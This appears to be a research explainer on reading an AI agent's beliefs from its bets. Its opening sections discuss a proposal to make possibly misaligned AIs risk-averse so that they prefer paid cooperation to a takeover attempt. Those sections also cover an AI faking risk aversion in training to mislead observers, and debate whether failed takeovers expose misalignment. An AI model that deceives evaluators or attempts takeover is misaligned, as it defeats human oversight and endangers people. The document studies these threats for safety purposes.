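Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case the AIs are misaligned. Suppose a risk-neutral AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources. To make cooperation more attractive, a developer would have to promise it more than half of those resources, and the AI would probably not believe such an offer. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate in return for a small payment.

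The full report, published by the research organisation Forethought, recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets the strength of its risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one makes it enormously rich, it cooperates when

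payment > (1/α) × ln(trust / (trust − credence in success)).

If α is 0.01 per dollar, trust is 0.51 and the credence in success is 0.50, the payment must be about $394. That equals a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the developer can pay only after five years, the payment rises to about $633. When trust is below the credence in success, no payment is large enough.

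This training would make some choices easier to interpret. A payment of 1,000 dollars would raise the AI's utility to 0.99995, leaving it almost nothing more to gain from total success. It would therefore refuse an offer of that amount only if it thought success at least about as likely as payment. An observer wouldn't need to know how much the AI hoped to gain, but would learn only which credence was higher. For example, the AI would accept if its credences in success and payment were 0.10 and 0.20, or if they were 0.80 and 0.90.

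Ordinary bets would become simpler as well. An agent with this utility function makes the same choices whatever its wealth and whatever unrelated risks it faces. If it buys n contracts on an event,

odds of credence = odds of price × e^(αn).

With an α of 0.01 and a credence of 0.80, the agent would buy 98 contracts at 60 cents whether it had $1,000 or $100,000. The observer wouldn't have to work out what the agent counts as its wealth, as with the formula in the section on risk aversion.

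But a prior stake in the event could distort the agent's bets much more. If the agent would receive a 100-dollar bonus when the event happened, its break-even price for a small YES contract would fall from 80 to 60 cents. With a 1,000-dollar bonus, it would fall to about 0.02 cents. With the same bonus, the agent with logarithmic utility in the section on prior stakes would still pay 67 cents.

Much weaker risk aversion would avoid most of this distortion. If α were 0.000001, the AI would be almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so its small bets would reveal its credences almost directly. The AI would still be very cautious about rebellion, but the payment needed in the earlier example would rise to about $3.94 million.

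### Objections and replies

The main doubt is whether caution learned from small gambles would carry over to an enormous one. One proposal is to offer an AI choices such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, train it to choose as the utility function requires, and let it spend what it wins. Developers could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000. According to Forethought, risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes in early experiments on language models.

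An AI might also fake risk aversion during training and so mislead an observer who relies on the intended utility function. With an α of 0.01 and complete trust, an AI should refuse 40 dollars only if its credence that it will gain 100 dollars is above 52%. If the AI were secretly risk-neutral, it might refuse with a credence of 45%, and the observer would overestimate its confidence.

Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instil than most goals, because developers can easily check whether an AI has chosen the right gamble and because many different strengths of risk aversion would provide protection. Michael Dickens, commenting on the forum version of the report, doubted that developers would know how to make a superintelligent AI risk-averse without also knowing how to give it the goals they wanted. Thornley replied that success is uncertain but likely enough to make the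 attempt worthwhile, and somewhat more likely with less powerful AIs.

The proposal offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain it could take control, since the AI would have to be even more confident that it would be paid. Thornley and MacAskill hope that developers can make deals with earlier, weaker AIs and use their work to align later ones. Much of that work would be hard to judge at the time, so they suggest paying for it later, which makes it more important that the AIs trust long-term promises.

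According to the report, an agent can consistently prefer a 51% chance of 394 dollars to a 50% chance of controlling everything, although this is unusual and may also seem irrational. An agent with such preferences still maximises expected utility, so an opponent can't exploit it in the usual ways, and it has no obvious reason to abandon them.

Ryan, a commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs*, argued that people might be better off with risk-seeking AIs. Such AIs would be more likely to attempt takeovers with little chance of success, and a failed attempt would be clearer evidence of misalignment than a disclosure made for payment. Cautious AIs might do nothing until other AIs took over.

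Thornley replied that even a risk-neutral AI would probably wait until it had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, which is a large risk for people to take. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. A developer could instead give a risk-averse AI some money and see whether it spent it on its own goals. A comment on *Risk-Averse AIs* compares this to giving 10 million dollars to an employee who claims to care only about the company's success. The employee's spending is evidence of what they want, but not of how likely they think any outcome is.

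Ryan then said that developers should probably prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones, given the choice, but still thought failed takeovers would be more convincing evidence. Ryan also worried that risk aversion could make misaligned AIs too cautious to accept any deal. In that case, refusing a deal would be weak evidence that an AI was confident of succeeding on its own.

Developers may also be unwilling to deploy a model that has accepted such a deal, and may keep retraining it until it refuses. Ryan warned that this could favour models with more worrying motives. Retraining would also make refusals harder to interpret, since an observer couldn't easily tell whether a model refused because it expected to gain more by refusing, because it distrusted the offer, or because it had learned in training to turn such offers down.

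## How can an evaluator work back from bets to credences?

Several unknowns can affect whether an AI refuses a promised payment, and one refusal doesn't let an observer separate their effects. An evaluator who controls the offers can include some where the agent's choice depends only on how it treats delay or risk. Those choices help the evaluator interpret the agent's bets on the event itself.

The procedure works best if the evaluator can save the agent's session and make each offer to a fresh copy. Every copy then has the same evidence and the same money, and no bet can hedge another.

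### Which offers to make

1. Record the agent's cash, its open positions, its instructions and anything else it would gain or lose if the event happened. This supplies the wealth figure and any known prior stakes.
2. Offer sure payments at different dates, including the settlement date. The answers give the discount factor, D.
3. Offer gambles with known chances. Very small gambles reveal probability weighting and loss aversion, because the curvature of utility hardly matters at that scale. Large gambles then reveal gamma.
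4. Offer a single YES contract and a single NO contract at various prices. The highest price the agent will pay for each gives a first estimate of its credence.
5. Let the agent choose how much to stake at several prices. This tests whether the gamma from the gambles also governs bets on the event, and can expose a fixed rule such as betting half the Kelly stake.

Experimenters often measure patience with a list of choices. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), people made ten choices between a fixed earlier payment and a later one that grew down the list. The analysis allowed for two kinds of impatience, a one-off penalty for any wait and a steady discount for each month. An evaluator needs at least two delays to separate them. Suppose an agent values a dollar due in a year at 90.9 cents. If its discounting is steady, it will value a dollar due in two years at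 82.6 cents. If any wait removes 5% of the value and steady discounting accounts for the rest of the loss, it will value the two-year dollar at 87 cents.

The order of the options can distort all these answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by replying with a single letter. When the two investments were identical, nine of the models put about 95% or more of the probability on one letter. An evaluator can cancel a steady bias like this by making each offer in both orders and averaging the results. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, so offering two options at a time is safer.

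Every offer should also name the same owner of the money. *I Choose For You* (2026) estimated people's gamma and discount factor together, with separate values for choices made for themselves and for someone else. Earlier sections showed that some language models' risk attitudes also change when the money belongs to a person.

### Fitting all the choices at once

An evaluator could calculate D first, then gamma, then the credence. But agents don't always make the same choice when they get the same offer twice, and an error in an early step carries over into the later ones. The evaluator can instead estimate all three together by finding the values that best explain all the choices, a method called joint maximum likelihood.

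The evaluator starts with a guess at every unknown, including the credence, and calculates the expected utility of each option in each choice. A formula then turns the difference into a probability:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference / noise)),

where the difference is the expected utility of A minus that of B, and the noise measures how erratic the agent is. With a difference of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities across all the choices gives the likelihood of the whole record. A computer then adjusts the guesses until that likelihood is as high as possible.

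The agent's choices among gambles with known chances don't depend on its credence in the event, so they determine gamma and the weighting function. Its bets on the event then determine the credence.

Andersen and colleagues (2010) used this method with 140 students at the University of Central Florida in the week before the 2008 American presidential election. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to 100 dollars. They also reported probabilities for several events, half of them under the quadratic scoring rule and half under the linear one, again for up to 100 dollars. The experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen lottery and one randomly chosen report, about 90 dollars in total on average.

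The utility function they fitted was

u(y) = (1 − e^(−αy^(1−r))) / α,

where y is the prize. This allows gamma to change with the amount at stake. The students' gamma rose from 0.49 for a prize of 25 dollars to 0.81 for a prize of 100, and the data rejected a constant gamma.

To see how a report enters the calculation, take a student who reports 75% under the quadratic rule. The student gets $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, so the expected utility of that report is

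credence × u(93.75) + (1 − credence) × u(43.75).

The method compares the expected utility of the agent's actual report with that of every other whole-number report from 0% to 100%, and searches for the credence that makes the actual reports most likely.

Correcting for risk moved some of the inferred beliefs a long way:

| Event | Average report | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
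| A man picked at random beats a woman picked at random on a test of empathy | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Winner of the presidency | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Winner leads the popular vote by at least 5 points | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Winner leads the popular vote by at least 10 points | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The second row refers to a win for Barack Obama. Reports near 50% hardly changed, because a risk-averse student has little reason to misstate them. The largest changes were for events the students thought likely or unlikely.

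The last two columns show that the inferred credence depends on the choice of model. Both models use the same reports and lottery choices, but one gives Obama an 80% chance and the other 93%. The rank-dependent model fitted the data significantly better. Its estimates also had more curvature in the students' utility, which implies that they had shaded their reports more. But its estimate of Obama's chances was much less precise, with a 95% interval that started at 0.75 and had no reliable upper end. Andersen and colleagues found the average report of 0.71 puzzling, since a prediction market at the time put Obama's chances at about 85%. The market figure makes some correction plausible, but it doesn't establish which model is right, because the students may have been less sure than the market.

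Joint estimation also shows how much uncertainty about risk attitudes adds to uncertainty about beliefs. In one version of the model, the estimated chance of a five-point win had a standard error of 0.079. When Andersen and colleagues treated the risk parameters as known exactly, the standard error fell to 0.054, which overstated the estimate's precision.

### Adapting the method to an AI agent

The students' model had no discount factor. An evaluator whose contracts settle in a year has to add one and include choices between sure payments in the same fit.

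If a model's internal workings are public, the evaluator can read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking the same question many times. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models. All twelve models in their study were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. For an investment with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, their estimates imply that the least risk-averse model would accept a sure return of about 8.7% instead, and the most risk-averse about 4.5%. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's gamma to correct another's bets.

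Buchanan and Foster also point out that, with some common utility functions, the difference in expected utility between two gambles shrinks towards zero as gamma rises. Under the choice formula, a very cautious agent then looks like one that chooses at random, and two quite different gammas can fit the same choices. They avoided this by using a utility function in which the difference changes steadily with risk aversion. Andersen and colleagues instead divided each difference by the gap between the best and worst possible utilities in that choice, which keeps the differences on a common scale.

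The method also assumes that the agent treats its own credences the same way it treats stated chances. Some small models strongly prefer known chances to unknown ones (see the earlier section). For such a model, the fit will give the wrong credence no matter how many choices it includes.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 1,000 dollars, no other stake in the event, and cash that earns 10% a year. It spends 250 dollars on YES contracts at 60 cents each, plus a fee of 1.68 cents per contract. The contracts settle in a year.

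The price alone implies a probability of 0.60. With the fee, each contract costs 61.68 cents. That money would otherwise have grown to 61.68 × 1.10 = 67.8 cents by settlement, so the agent gains on average only if its credence is above 0.678.

The agent gets 250 / 0.6168, or 405 contracts, and its other 750 dollars grow to 825. It will therefore have 1,230 dollars if the event happens and 825 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.49. The odds of 0.678 are 2.11. If the agent's gamma is 1,

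odds of credence = 2.11 × 1.49 = 3.15,

which is a credence of 0.76. If its gamma is 2, the ratio counts twice, the odds are 2.11 × 1.49² = 4.69, and the credence is 0.82.

| What the evaluator takes into account | Result |
|---|---|
| Price | 0.60 |
| Price and fee | 0.62 |
| Price, fee and wait | 0.68 |
| Price, fee, wait and stake, with a gamma of 1 | 0.76 |
| Price, fee, wait and stake, with a gamma of 2 | 0.82 |

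The next table starts from the estimate of 0.76 and shows how far it would move if one of the inputs were different:

| If in fact | The credence changes by |
|---|---|
| there was no fee | −1.4 points |
| cash earned 5% | −2.3 points |
| cash earned 15% | +2.3 points |
| the contracts settled in two years | +5.1 points |
| gamma was 0.5 | −3.8 points |
| gamma was 2 | +6.5 points |
| the agent counted 2,000 dollars as its wealth | −4.0 points |
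| the agent would also get 500 dollars if the event happened | +5.7 points |
| the agent was betting half the Kelly stake | +8.0 points |

The fee is easy to look up but matters little. The most important inputs are the agent's idea of its own wealth, its rule for sizing bets, and gamma, which are also the inputs an evaluator is least likely to find in a trading record.

Capping the stake at 25 dollars wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would spend all 25 and the evaluator would learn only that its credence was at least slightly above 0.68. Offers of a single contract are more useful. Suppose the agent will pay up to 69 cents for one YES contract, fee included. Risk hardly affects such a small purchase, so the agent's credence is about 0.69 × 1.10 = 0.76, whether its gamma is 1 or 2. The 250-dollar stake then shows that its gamma is 1. This assumes that the agent isn't loss-averse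 and doesn't distort probabilities, which is why the procedure includes very small gambles with known chances.

### Bounds that assume less

An evaluator who doubts the utility function assumed for the agent can use only the bets the agent is willing to buy. Delay, fees and risk aversion only make the agent less willing to buy a bet, so each purchase still sets a lower bound on its credence that the bet will win.

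Suppose the agent's credence is 0.76. It buys a single YES contract for 68 cents and, in another copy of the session, a single NO contract for 21 cents. Without knowing D or gamma, the evaluator can conclude that the agent's credence is between 0.68 and 0.79. If the evaluator also knows that D is 0.909, the range narrows to between 0.75 and 0.77.

Suppose another agent has the same credence and the same D, but a lost dollar matters 2.25 times as much to it as a dollar gained. It might pay at most 53 cents for YES and 11 cents for NO. The range would be 0.58 to 0.88, which is much less informative but still correct. A point estimate that ignored loss aversion and used only the YES price would put this agent's credence at about 0.58.

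The evaluator can also get a range from the point-estimate formula by trying every plausible combination of inputs. For the 250-dollar bet, a gamma between 0.5 and 2 and an interest rate between 5% and 15% give credences from 0.69 to 0.84. This range depends on more assumptions than one based on single purchases. If the agent were betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, for example, this range would be wrong, but the bounds from single purchases would still hold.

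Even those bounds can fail, because an agent may buy contracts it expects to lose money on. An agent that overweights small chances may buy NO at 3 cents when it thinks the event is 98% likely, and one that enjoys gambling or has a hidden bonus may do the same.

### Checking the estimate

The evaluator should keep some offers out of the fit and check whether the fitted values predict how the agent responds to them. In the worked example, a gamma of 1 with a credence of 0.76 and a gamma of 2 with a credence of 0.82 explain the 250-dollar bet equally well. But if YES fell to 50 cents, with the same fee and wait, an agent with the first pair of values would spend 440 dollars and an agent with the second would spend 335.

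It is better to leave a whole price or type of offer out of the fit, as Smolin and Wilder did, than a random selection of choices, because a choice is easy to predict from nearly identical ones. The fitted values should also predict better than a crude rule, such as assuming that the agent always stakes the same amount.

The evaluator can repeat the bets in computing time instead of dollars, or describe them as insurance instead of a wager. If the inferred credence changes with the currency, the event probably affects how much the agent values at least one of the currencies. If the credence stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the event affects neither, because the event could change the value of both by the same factor.

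Some variation is noise, so the evaluator should compare the change between wordings with the change between repeats of the same wording. Yamin and colleagues did this with stated probabilities in their medical experiment, asking for each probability again after telling the model that they would score it by its squared error. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did between repeats, but those from Llama 4 Scout changed much more.

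The evaluator can compare the credence inferred from a bet with a stated probability by asking another copy of the saved session how likely the event is. If the copy says 85%, the bet in the worked example fits that answer only if gamma is about 2.5. If the evaluator had estimated from the gambles that gamma was between 0.8 and 1.2, the bet would imply a credence between 74% and 77%. The two measures would then conflict, but the evaluator couldn't tell from the conflict alone which was wrong. The agent may state a probability it doesn't act on, or its attitude to risk may differ between gambles and bets on events.

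The evaluator shouldn't choose gamma to make the numbers agree. Yamin and colleagues used models' stated probabilities to estimate the costs behind their medical decisions. When they added random errors that shifted those probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost estimate changed by no more than 2.5%. But an evaluator couldn't use those costs to test whether the stated probabilities were sincere, because the cost estimates already assume that they are. A consistent bias in one direction would also be a bigger threat to the estimates than random errors.

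### When to report only a range

Before estimating anything, the evaluator should check that the agent understands the offers. Fish and colleagues screened their models this way before interpreting the models' attitudes to risk. An agent that picks a sure 5 dollars over a sure 10 fails this check, and the evaluator can't infer its credences from its bets under any utility function.

If the agent passes, a range is still the better result in several situations:

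- Two models of choice fit about equally well but give different credences. If one gave 0.80 and the other 0.93, "0.80 to 0.93" would be more honest than either number.
- The fitted values don't predict the choices left out of the fit.
- The answer changes more between wordings or currencies than between repeats.
- The event may change what money is worth to the agent, and the evaluator can't measure by how much.

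In the last case, the bets alone put no limits on the credence. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that this is true even if the agent's choices look as though money has the same value in every outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes finding the belief and finding the relative value of money as two sides of one problem, so learning either gives the other. A limit on the relative value of money therefore gives a limit on the credence. If the evaluator is confident that a dollar is worth between half and twice as much to the agent when the event happens as when it doesn't, the 250-dollar bet with a gamma of 1 implies a credence between 0.61 and 0.86. If the evaluator can't defend any such limit, the evaluator has no range to report.

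### When to ask the model instead

The full procedure takes dozens of offers, and its result depends on every input in the sensitivity table. Asking the model directly for its probability takes one prompt and requires none of those inputs. For the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the stated answer was nearly as informative as all the other measures combined. Asking is therefore better when a capable model has the evidence, has shown on similar questions that it acts on the probabilities it states, and has no apparent reason to distort its answer.

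Asking the agent for its credence is also better for very unlikely events. If prices move in whole cents, an agent with a credence of 0.001 and one with a credence of 0.008 will both refuse YES at 1 cent, though one thinks the event eight times as likely. Asking is also better for claims that will never settle, and for events decades away, where a small error in the annual interest rate becomes a large error in D.

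Bets are worth the extra trouble when the evaluator doubts the agent's stated probability, for example because training rewarded the model for sounding confident. Even then, the evaluator may not need a precise credence. If the agent says an event is only 10% likely but buys YES a few times at 40 cents, that is strong evidence that it thinks the event is more likely than it says, provided that it has no reason to hedge.
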